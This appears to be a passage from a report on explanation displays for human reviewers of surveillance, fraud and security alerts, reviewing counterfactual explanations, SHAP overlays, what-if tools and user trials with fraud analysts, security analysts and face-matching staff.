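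The overlay helps least when the model is wrong for plausible reasons. Ozturk and colleagues note that methods applied after the decision often produce similar heat maps for correct and incorrect predictions. Heat maps can help operators spot false alerts only if they tend to look different on those alerts, and the difference has to be large when most alerts are correct. In Western Australia, 283 alerts were correct and 9 were incorrect, so a warning sign in the overlay would have to be about 31 times as common among false alerts as among true ones before an alert with that sign was as likely to be false as true. For the Charlotte shoplifting system, which had 30 correct alerts and 11 false ones, the sign would have to be just under three times as common.

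## What counterfactual displays show an operator

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have cleared an alert. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at an income of £45,000. The explanation shows the applicant one way the model's output depends on the facts of the case, but not how the model works internally.

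### How software finds a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a statement that gives new values for some variables and the score the model would then have returned, with all other variables unchanged. Many such statements are true of any one case. The ideal one changes the case as little as possible, and the software looks for it by solving

min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

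The flagged case is *x*, and *x*′ is an altered version of it. *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered version, *y*′ is the target score, and *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two versions. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and *λ* sets how much that penalty counts. The software finds the best *x*′ for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* and searches again, repeating until the score is close enough to the target. The search changes the case and keeps the model's weights fixed, unlike training, which adjusts the weights to fit the cases.

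A counterfactual that is meant to just reach the alert threshold can miss it and still raise an alert. In one demonstration, researchers looked for changes to three women's medical records that would bring their predicted diabetes risk to 0.5, and all three altered records scored 0.51. With an alert threshold of 0.50, all three would still have raised alerts. A dashboard should therefore target a score below the threshold and check each counterfactual's score before showing it.

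The suggested distance is

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

where the sum runs over the features *k*. MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a case's value for that feature and the median value. Dividing by it lets a feature that varies widely move further at the same cost. Adding up absolute differences, instead of their squares, tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to read.

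The data used to calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD) can change which counterfactual the operator sees. Suppose payments typically lie $50 from the median amount and 3 hours from the median time. Reducing a flagged payment by $100 is a distance of 2, and moving it by 3 hours is a distance of 1. If either change would clear the alert, the display shows the change in time because its distance is smaller. If the bank used only business payments, which typically lie $200 from the median amount, the distance for the amount would fall to 0.5 and the display would show the change in amount.

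The formula fails for most yes/no features because it divides by the MAD, which is zero unless the cases split evenly between yes and no. Developers then have to set the distance between "yes" and "no" themselves.

### Two ways to clear one alert

Suppose the security team in the door example raises the alert threshold from 0.35 to 0.50. The after-hours entry through an unfamiliar door scores 0.80 and still raises an alert. Without the after-hours entry the score would be 0.30, and without the unfamiliar door it would be 0.20, so either change would clear the alert.

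An operator could not work this out from the attribution bars, because subtracting the after-hours bar of 0.30 from the score leaves 0.50, which is still enough for an alert. The counterfactuals also distinguish this model from the one without an interaction. Both models had the same bars, but in the one without an interaction, only a familiar door would clear the alert.

Showing both counterfactuals gives the operator two facts to check, but almost all methods produce only one counterfactual, according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). If the screen shows only that an entry during office hours would have cleared the alert, the operator may check the door's clock, find it correct and confirm the alert. If the screen shows only that entry through a familiar door would have cleared it, the operator may look up the person's office, find that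 it changed yesterday and dismiss the alert. Both counterfactuals are true of the same model, and whoever chooses which one to show influences what operators check and therefore what they decide.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance function can change a counterfactual. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with an above-average prediction, they searched for a change that would make the prediction average. With one distance function, the counterfactual lowered the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With the MAD-weighted distance, it kept the grade average the same and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34.

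People also often prefer a counterfactual other than the closest one. In a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the closest counterfactual in 63.81% of cases. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard quality measures with people's ratings on three datasets and found generally weak correlations. These results weaken the case for choosing a counterfactual by distance alone, although preferences and ratings do not show which one would help an operator catch a false alert.

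A feature's absence from a counterfactual doesn't prove that the model ignored it. In the law school example, the MAD-weighted counterfactuals changed the race of the black students but not of the white ones. The changes for black students show that the model used race. An operator who saw only a white student's counterfactual, with its lower exam score, could wrongly conclude that the model ignored race.

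### Impossible changes, model updates and evasion

The search can produce cases that could not exist. The law school data coded race as 0 or 1, but some counterfactuals gave it values such as 0.3 or −0.4, and one reduced a grade average to −1.6. Developers can prevent such results by restricting each feature to valid values, but impossible combinations of valid values are harder to exclude.

Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent, partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records, and an error can affect one field without affecting the others. Operators can use counterfactuals in the same way. Nobody can change the time they entered a building last night, so a counterfactual about the time gives that person nothing to act on, but the operator can still check whether the clock was wrong.

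Sometimes a counterfactual adds little to a plain statement of the cause. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts, compared the two kinds of explanation in scenes from smart environments. In one scene, nobody could have changed any of the relevant conditions, and the explanations differed only in wording. An alert usually concerns something that has already happened, so "the door was unfamiliar" may sometimes serve an operator as well as a counterfactual would.

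A counterfactual holds only for the model and threshold that produced it. If the security team lowered the threshold to 0.25, an unfamiliar door during office hours, which scores 0.30, would raise an alert, making the earlier counterfactual false. Retraining the model can have the same effect, especially because the search favours cases just across the threshold, where a small change in score can reverse the result. Interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value, are designed to be more robust. An operator who cites a counterfactual when overriding an alert should also record the model version and threshold, or a later reviewer may not be able to reproduce it.

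People can also use counterfactuals to evade detection. An intruder could learn from the door example to come during office hours, and a fraud counterfactual can reveal the payment size that avoids review. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that organisations want to prevent this, but argue that a counterfactual discloses little about the algorithm. That is true of a single counterfactual, but someone who collected many could work out roughly where the threshold lies. Showing counterfactuals only to operators reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because staff can commit fraud too.

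### Faces and video clips

The smallest change to an image's pixels that reverses the output may be invisible. Computer vision researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and use it to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues describe it as "a counterfactual by a different name". The altered images seem to fall slightly outside the range of real photographs. For a face alert, the software could return a picture that looks identical to the original but scores below the threshold. The operator would learn that a tiny change could undo the match, but not whether the two photographs showed the same person. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals for images needed more work before anyone could rely on them.

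Limiting the search to realistic faces would not fully solve the problem. The display might show that the match would disappear if the passer-by had a narrower jaw, but someone with a different jaw is a different person. It would be more useful to change the conditions, for example by removing a pair of sunglasses. If the score then fell below the threshold, the operator would have a reason to doubt the match. However, the software would have to generate the eyes behind the lenses, and the new score would depend partly on what it generated. Comparing the alert with other frames of the same person avoids this, because the differences between frames are recorded by the camera.

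The DAART developers proposed, but did not test, a counterfactual for video that would show the scene without its anomalous elements. The operator would be able to see the difference as long as the software removed whole objects instead of adjusting scattered pixels. Removing whole objects may also suit people better, since Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Delaney and colleagues in which people who made their own counterfactuals for images made broader, more typical changes.

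Another solution is to build the model on named measurements. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) used such a model to assess how well stroke survivors move. As a patient raises a hand to their mouth, a sensor estimates the positions of their joints, and the model scores the movement from joint angles and distances. In one case, the display showed how far a shoulder measurement and an elbow measurement would have to fall for the score to change from full to limited range of motion. A viewer can compare that statement with the video. A shop system that measured how long someone stood at a shelf could offer a similar explanation, but a system that worked directly from pixels could not.

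### What an operator needs from a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or obtain a different one in future. The last purpose has no equivalent for an operator, who has to judge whether an alert about a past or present event is true.

Like an attribution, a counterfactual cannot settle that question, because it describes only the system. The researchers give the example of somebody who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The counterfactual "if they were not a Capricorn, I would trust them less" accurately describes that belief but gives no evidence about whether the person deserves trust.

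The second purpose, contesting a decision, is closest to an operator's work. An applicant who learns that low income led to a refusal can check whether the lender recorded their income correctly. Without that information, they might have to search tens of thousands of items for the error. An operator can likewise use a counterfactual to find which recorded fact to check, whatever explanation the law entitles the flagged person to, and can often consult records that person cannot see. If the recorded fact is correct and has no innocent explanation, the counterfactual gives the operator no reason to override the alert.

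### What-if tools

A what-if tool lets operators change a feature themselves and see the new score. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, recommends giving analysts such tools so they can test how sensitive a model is to its features and how the features interact. It also suggests showing which rules a combination of features meets or breaches.

In the door example, an operator who knows the person has moved offices can test a familiar door, even if the software would have displayed the other counterfactual. The tool therefore makes good use of information that operators have but the model lacks.

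CREST also warns that people can rationalise almost any set of features, particularly when it fits a story they already believe. It makes this point about displays that highlight a few features, but what-if tools carry a similar risk. An operator who wants to clear a queue can keep changing features until the score falls below the threshold, and with enough features to try, some change will usually work. A log of the attempts would help a supervisor tell whether the operator was checking a known fact or looking for an excuse to dismiss the alert.

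*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) recommends counterfactuals for computer security analysts because they suggest what to investigate next. The survey covers 119 records but cites no trial to support this. It also lists obstacles to explanations of every kind: poor integration with analysts' tools, a mismatch with the concepts analysts work with, and delays to live investigations. An analyst can follow up a counterfactual about a login from a known device, but probably not one about a 12% fall in an abstract traffic statistic.

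*User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) describes a similar tool in medicine, a display with sliders for changing the probabilities of 13 abnormalities. The study examined users' trust, which is a poor measure of success for an operator's tool because a good tool should reduce trust in a wrong alert.

A what-if tool leaves the model unchanged. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which seventy healthcare professionals changed a model by editing its training data and retraining it. Those who saw both an overview of the data and a SHAP-based explanation of the model produced more accurate models than those who saw only one. Changing a model in this way comes closer to contesting it than dismissing an alert does, but surveillance organisations may not want to allow it, since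 Western Australia's police do not even let operators configure the system.

### Experiments with users

Some experiments test whether counterfactuals help people learn how a system behaves. Warren, Keane and colleagues taught non-experts to predict the output of a standard equation for blood alcohol, using counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or neither. Kenny and colleagues report that accuracy on new cases was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. The gain was small. Because the equation's output was correct by definition, participants had no wrong outputs to catch.

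Röber and colleagues note that earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether counterfactuals improve objective understanding. In their online experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with an AI model. Each participant saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The researchers claim that ranges are superior, but the differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant. None of the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the model's output.

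When participants could accept the AI's estimate or give their own, those who had seen ranges chose the AI's more often than the control group did. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The AI was generally more accurate than the participants, so relying on it was usually sensible. But an explanation that makes people rely more on a good system could also make them accept its mistakes, and the researchers did not test this separately.

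Lee and Chew did test it, with seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years of experience, and ten students with none. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors, assessed each movement, and then saw the AI's assessment and could change their own. They judged eight cases with a chart of the three most important features, chosen with SHAP, and eight with the same chart plus counterfactuals. The AI was wrong on five cases in each set. The table shows the effect of adding the counterfactuals, and the change in F1, on a 100-point scale, from participants' first assessments to their final ones.

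| Measure | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs accepted | 11 fewer out of 35 | 28 fewer out of 50 |
| Right AI outputs rejected | 6 more out of 21 | 4 more out of 30 |
| Change in F1 when the AI was wrong, chart only | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Change in F1 when the AI was wrong, with counterfactuals | −2.8 | −14.0 |
| Average time per decision | 70 seconds, up from 49 | 80 seconds, up from 63 |

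The paper's main result is that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is the net gain in correct decisions, 29 out of 136, and includes cases in which the AI was right. The effect was larger for wrong outputs alone, where participants accepted 39 fewer out of 85, but they also rejected ten more of the 51 right outputs. Even with counterfactuals, both groups were less accurate after seeing a wrong AI output than in their own first assessments.

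The students became much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The therapists mainly became more sceptical, rejecting an extra 31% of the wrong outputs and an extra 29% of the right ones. Across both groups, average trust in the AI fell from 73.78 to 45.20 out of 100, which was closer to its accuracy of 37.5%. Participants always saw the counterfactuals in addition to the feature chart and spent longer on each case, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. With only 17 participants, the size of any effect is also uncertain.

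The task resembles the review of behaviour alerts more than most laboratory tasks do, because participants judged people's movements in short videos. The results are much less informative about face matches, where the system has no named measurements for a counterfactual to change. The error rate in the task was also far higher than that of a precise surveillance system. If operators in Western Australia had reacted to counterfactuals as the therapists did, they would have caught about three more of the nine false alerts and dismissed about 81 more of the 283 correct ones. Operators who knew how rarely the system was wrong would probably be less sceptical, but they might also catch fewer of its mistakes.

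## Trials with fraud and security analysts

Researchers can test explanation overlays on fraud and computer security analysts, who review alerts for a living, but one early test relied mostly on students.

### Students with simplified alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 people in total. The "alerts" were predictions about income and school grades, which participants could judge from general knowledge.

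In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates reviewed ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person and the model's confidence, and decided whether the classification was right. Then they saw the SHAP values and answered again. Their accuracy was 0.59 without SHAP and 0.61 with it. The researchers treated a gap of less than 0.05 as too small to matter, and a statistical test showed that the true gap was very probably within that margin, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. However, participants judged each case twice in a row, so some may have stuck to their first answer.

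The second experiment avoided this problem by showing all the information at once. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, saw some predictions about pupils' mathematics grades with SHAP and others without. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or multiplying them by 2.6.

Participants also wrote down their reasons. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people without SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a large SHAP value for absences. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of the fourteen cases and concluded that large values can draw attention to features people would otherwise ignore. Chance may explain some of the shifts, because the researchers looked specifically for words whose frequency differed a lot between the groups.

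Extra attention helps only if the feature separates true alerts from false ones, and a large bar doesn't guarantee that. In written reflections after the first experiment, one group noticed that a capital gain had lowered the model's confidence, found this counter-intuitive, and discounted it. Such corrections were too rare, or too often mistaken, to raise accuracy noticeably. Participants cited the model's confidence more than anything except the facts about each person.

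### Two trials with the same three fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, using real payments to an online retailer. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a fraud detection company. The retailer's model, a random forest, gives each payment a risk score. Software approves low-scoring payments and rejects high-scoring ones, so the analysts mostly review the uncertain cases in between. They can see the addresses, the buyer's device and the card's history.

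The trial had three stages. Analysts first reviewed 200 payments without the model's score, then 200 with it. In the last stage, they also saw explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models. They reviewed 300 payments with each method. The overlay listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

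Accuracy was 62.0% with the payment data alone and fell to 51.0% when analysts also saw the score. With explanations it was between 56.5% and 59.7%. According to the paper's abstract, all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone. However, none of these gains was statistically significant. Analysts took 59.5 seconds per payment with the data alone, 44.6 with the score and between 43.0 and 50.3 with explanations.

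Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's real review queue. The analysts approved most payments and caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud, which pushed their accuracy down towards 50% in this sample. If they had made errors at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been slightly higher with explanations (about 78% to 80%) than with the data alone (about 77%), and lowest with the score (about 72%).

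In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the trial with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the 15% fraud rate and used 500 payments for each display. Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they do in their normal work. Two more displays served as placebos. One listed random features from the model, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the number of cents in the price.

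The researchers also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the percentage of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With their estimates filled in, the formula is

regret = 100 × (3 × *F* + 0.8 × *D*) / (4 × *L*)

*F* is the value of the fraudulent payments that analysts approved, *D* the value of the legitimate payments they declined, and *L* the value of all legitimate payments. The 4 in the denominator is the current sale, counted as 1, plus expected later sales, counted as 3. A wrongly declined customer has an estimated 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. Missed fraud costs three times the payment, a figure the researchers chose after talking to the analysts.

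Perfect decisions would give a regret of zero. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would give 13.2% and declining everything 20%. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague always decides correctly, but added 600 seconds to the time for each escalated payment. The table also shows the average time without this penalty, calculated from the escalation rate.

| Display | Regret (%) | Seconds per case | Seconds without penalty | Fraud caught (%) | Escalated (%) |
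|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 48.1 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 42.1 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 49.1 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 52.6 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

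The score made analysts faster, and their accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%. Regret, which weights missed fraud more heavily than declined legitimate payments, hardly changed because the improvement came from declining fewer legitimate payments. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve regret or any measure of error. TreeSHAP explanations added 16 seconds per case, about ten from the analysts' own review and six from more frequent escalation.

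Analysts caught about 49% of the fraud with the score alone, about 38% with TreeSHAP, and about 39% with a placebo that showed random features. Since the placebo produced nearly the same result as TreeSHAP, the content of the SHAP explanation probably did not cause the drop. Each display had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the drop amounts to roughly eight cases, and it was not statistically significant.

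Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. LIME also produced the highest regret, although that difference may be due to chance. Analysts were less confident with placebo explanations, which suggests that they recognised poor explanations, but their decisions were about as good as with real ones. An organisation that chose an overlay by asking its analysts how confident they felt could therefore end up with slower reviews and no better decisions.

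In interviews afterwards, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense and working faster as a result. Another carefully read and double-checked them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against other data, and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been.

The trial has important limits. The three analysts were the organisation's entire team for this work, so the researchers could randomise payments but not people. The analysts first saw the payment data alone, then with the score, then with explanations as well, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. By the end, they had more practice and may have learned to ignore the overlay, which would make TreeSHAP look slow by comparison. Unlike in their normal work, they got no feedback on their mistakes. Feedback might have taught them to use the explanations better.

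Unlike Weerts and colleagues, Amarasinghe and colleagues did not test whether the displays were equivalent. Their results make a large benefit from these explanations unlikely in this setting, but a small benefit or a small harm remains possible. The trial used payments for which the model's confidence was low, so it gives little information about explanations for wrong alerts with high confidence.

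The score itself also had opposite effects in the two trials, lowering accuracy by 11 percentage points in 2021 and raising it by almost 6 in 2022. The different fraud rates do not directly explain this, because applying the 2021 error rates to a queue with 15% fraud still gives higher accuracy with the data alone. The analysts may have behaved differently when half of the payments were fraudulent, or the smaller samples in 2021 may have produced a misleading result.

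### Similar past cases

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) proposes a display that shows analysts the outcomes of similar earlier cases, which an attribution does not include. The software finds past payments that resemble the flagged one and plots them around it. The distance between points shows how similar the payments are, and colours show which ones were fraudulent. If most of the close neighbours were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

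The software can measure similarity by comparing SHAP values instead of the payments themselves. This groups payments that the model scored for similar reasons and shows how often it was right in those cases. For example, if the model treats payments above $10,000 differently, it may have scored payments of $9,990 and $10,010 from the same shop for different reasons, even though they look almost identical.

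The researchers estimated the benefit by simulating analysts who weighted each past case by one divided by its distance. Suppose a false alarm lies at distance 1 and two frauds lie at distances 2 and 4. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the simulated analyst's confidence in fraud is 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. An analyst who ignored distance would be 67% confident.

On fraud data from a Dutch bank, these simulated analysts were mostly better than the model's confidence at ranking true alerts above false ones. They generally needed about 20 past cases to do so, which suggests showing only the closest case would not be enough. The method also worked on two other datasets but mostly did worse than the model on a fourth, the income data from the SHAP experiment.

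Real analysts may not weigh cases as consistently as the simulation did. Four fraud analysts at the bank, Rabobank, tried the dashboard and rated its usefulness 5.64 out of 7 on average, but the researchers did not measure whether it improved the analysts' decisions. Such ratings are weak evidence, given that the retailer's analysts felt more confident without making better decisions. The display also depends on correct records. If an analyst cleared a fraudulent payment and nobody noticed, that payment would appear on the plot as a reason to clear the next one.

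### Interviews and experiments in computer security

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's networks for intrusions. Its analysts traditionally work with alerts from written rules, which are easy to explain. For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one such centre. They compared an alert from a written rule with alerts from a neural network. The rule was triggered by more than 50 connection requests from one address within a second. For the neural network's alerts, participants saw the three features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores.

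One participant praised SHAP and LIME for showing features they "never would have thought of checking". This supports the finding that SHAP can redirect attention, but an unexpected feature may be a useful clue or a quirk of the training data. One of the top three features in the SHAP example was "No next header for IPv6", a technical detail of how data travels over a network. An analyst cannot tell from this detail alone whether an attack took place.

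Participants thought the explanations gave them too little information and control to make a decision, and saved no time compared with the written rule. They also did not know how to influence the model's future predictions, and better attributions would not give them the power to contest the system. Several other requests were for context, such as where the sensor was, what earlier analysts had concluded about the same type of alert, and how often the model had been right. The interviews record opinions about one example at one organisation, so they are more useful for designing a trial than for predicting its result.

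*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation on a prototype security dashboard. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each reviewed 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The AI recommended a classification, and participants decided whether the alert was a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

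| Explanation style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

This is one of the more positive results for explanations. Every group received an explanation, and the confidence display was the closest to a score alone. Accuracy was 17 percentage points higher with the combined display than with the confidence display. Counterfactuals also did significantly better than the confidence display, though participants found them the most demanding.

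The paper does not report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, so the gain may have come from following good advice more often rather than catching its mistakes. Participants' trust in the AI rose from 54.2 with the confidence display to 77.9 with the combined one, which fits that explanation. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. Rajhans describes the 23% of changed answers as "justified", but the measure counts every change, whether it corrected an error or introduced one. Each style's accuracy is based on only 96 judgements. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and acknowledges that the findings need testing in larger field studies.

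### Showing fewer features

The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so that the important information appeared in one place. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with an assistant that learns from past investigations which groups of features are useful for each kind of alert, and shows only those. The researchers lacked records from real analysts, so they trained the assistant on the choices of simulated ones.

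Thirteen people used the assistant to classify network events, but only one had used an intrusion detection system before. The dashboard presented evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. In every condition, participants could see SHAP values for the features on the screen, along with typical values from past data, so the experiment tested the selection of features and not the benefit of SHAP.

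Accuracy rose from 65.4% with all features to 86.5% with the selected ones, a gain of 11 correct answers out of 52, and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Seven of the 11 came from one type of case, a harmless event that the AI had mistaken for an attack. Nobody recognised it as harmless with all the features shown, but seven of the 13 participants did with the selected features.

This is direct evidence of people catching more of a system's false alarms, but each participant saw only one false alarm in each condition. When participants could switch between the selected features and the full set, they again missed every false alarm, and overall accuracy fell back to 65.4%. Participants always did this condition last, so fatigue may have contributed. The alerts also differed between conditions, although the researchers had matched them closely.

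Hiding features may suit novices better than experienced analysts, who can often use details that would distract a beginner. It also gives the software control over which evidence the analyst sees. If the software hides the fact that would clear an alert, the analyst cannot override the alert for the right reason.

### An AI companion that gathers evidence

Other software collects evidence instead of explaining a score. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an AI companion that they built during about 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers joined the centre as analysts. The companion uses a language model to investigate an alert in the same way as the centre's staff:

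1. It reads the ticket, the record that describes the alert.
2. It checks whether outside addresses have a reputation for malicious activity.
3. It searches the centre's logs for the internal computer involved and looks up who owns it.
4. It drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action.

The system can read records but cannot change them, and an analyst decides how to close the ticket. Banstola and colleagues compared 108 of its drafts with the reports that six analysts filed from late April to the end of July 2026. The analysts often accepted a draft's evidence but drew their own conclusion. They reused some or all of the draft text on 91% of tickets, but agreed with the verdict on only 67% and kept the recommendation on 69%.

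Analysts changed the verdict on 36 tickets. In 34 cases they chose a less serious one, usually changing "uncertain" to "benign". Fifteen of these cases involved the same pattern, a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious by itself but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common these tunnels were there, information the companion lacked. On another ticket, the companion mistook a malware sample in the alert's background references for one found on the computer, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

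Analysts did override the companion, but the figures also show where they might have relied on it too much. They closed as benign all 38 tickets that it had called benign. Nobody independently checked the outcomes, so the comparison would not have revealed any attack that the companion missed among those tickets. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it, and three people accounted for 100 of the 108. The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% for the heaviest users is based on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes.

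Adding screenshots to the companion's findings seems to have greatly increased its use. At first, the companion displayed its findings only as text, and analysts used it on three tickets in the sample in more than four weeks. After the developers added screenshots of the reputation services and other sources it had used, analysts used it on 105 more tickets and reused at least some of the screenshots on 90% of them. The language model wrote the text and could have made up a finding, but it could not produce images, so a screenshot let analysts check the source without repeating the search. This was not a controlled comparison, and analysts may also have become more familiar with the tool over time.

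Analysts could also rewrite the companion's instructions, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. This gives them more influence than dismissing alerts one at a time, because the new instructions also apply to later investigations. It does not let them change the detection system that raises the alerts, so an analyst can have the companion handle false alarms about student tunnels faster but has to ask someone else to stop the alarms.

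### What carries over to camera operators

None of these studies involved people who review camera alerts, who work with different evidence. A fraud analyst doesn't see the fraud itself and has to infer it from records such as an address or a card's history. An overlay can highlight a record the analyst would otherwise have missed. An operator reviewing a face match already has both faces on the screen, so this kind of guidance may be more useful for a behaviour alert, where the operator has to find one person's movements in a crowded clip.

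The share of mistaken alerts also differs. Only about 15% of the payments that reached the fraud analysts were fraudulent, so they had good reason to expect each case to be legitimate. In Western Australia, about 97% of face alerts were correct, so an operator there would learn to expect a correct match. An overlay that had no effect on fraud analysts' decisions might still lead such an operator to accept a false match, or help them notice it.

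Delay and error also have different consequences in face recognition than in fraud review. Ten extra seconds of review matter more when the flagged person is walking away. An uncertain fraud analyst can escalate the payment to a colleague, who may phone the customer. Police usually settle a doubtful face match by approaching the person, which burdens someone who may have done nothing wrong. A measure of regret for face recognition would have to include that burden, and police and passers-by would probably disagree about its size.

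Evidence from outside the model would probably help camera operators too. A camera dashboard could show more frames of the same person, or earlier alerts from the same camera with their outcomes, much as the companion supplied screenshots and Rabobank's dashboard showed past payments. The police would need to record the outcomes of false alerts reliably, and showing past alerts about other people would raise privacy problems.

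The design of the 2022 fraud trial would also suit camera alerts. Researchers could compare the score alone with a real heat map and with a placebo, such as a map taken from a different alert, and measure operators' decisions instead of their confidence. The main obstacle is the number of alerts needed. The fraud trial had about 75 fraudulent payments for each display, which was too few to detect moderate effects. At Western Australia's rate of nine false alerts in 292, researchers would need more than 2,400 alerts for each display to include 75 false ones. They could add false alerts to make the trial smaller, but this might make operators more suspicious than they are at work.

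## Laboratory experiments on catching the system's mistakes

Laboratory experiments can avoid the shortage of test cases that limited the fraud trials, because researchers know the right answer to every case and can choose how often the system is wrong. But most participants are novices, and their mistakes harm nobody. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how people use a machine's advice than to how often a police unit would make mistakes.

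### Picking a face from the software's list

Australia's passport office uses face recognition software to look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software finds the existing passport photographs most similar to the applicant's, and staff check the results. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people check such results. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidate photographs from a database of more than a million. In half of the trials, one of the eight was an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the matching photograph or answer that there wasn't one.

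| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff, who used the software in their daily work, did no better than untrained people. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, more than either group, but would never have caught a fraud. The review staff's individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to their years in the job.

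Facial examiners, who handle suspected fraud cases and receive more training, were about 20 percentage points more accurate. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong person much less often. An operator needs the same skill to dismiss a false match. Only seven examiners took part, and the experiment can't show whether their accuracy came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural talent.

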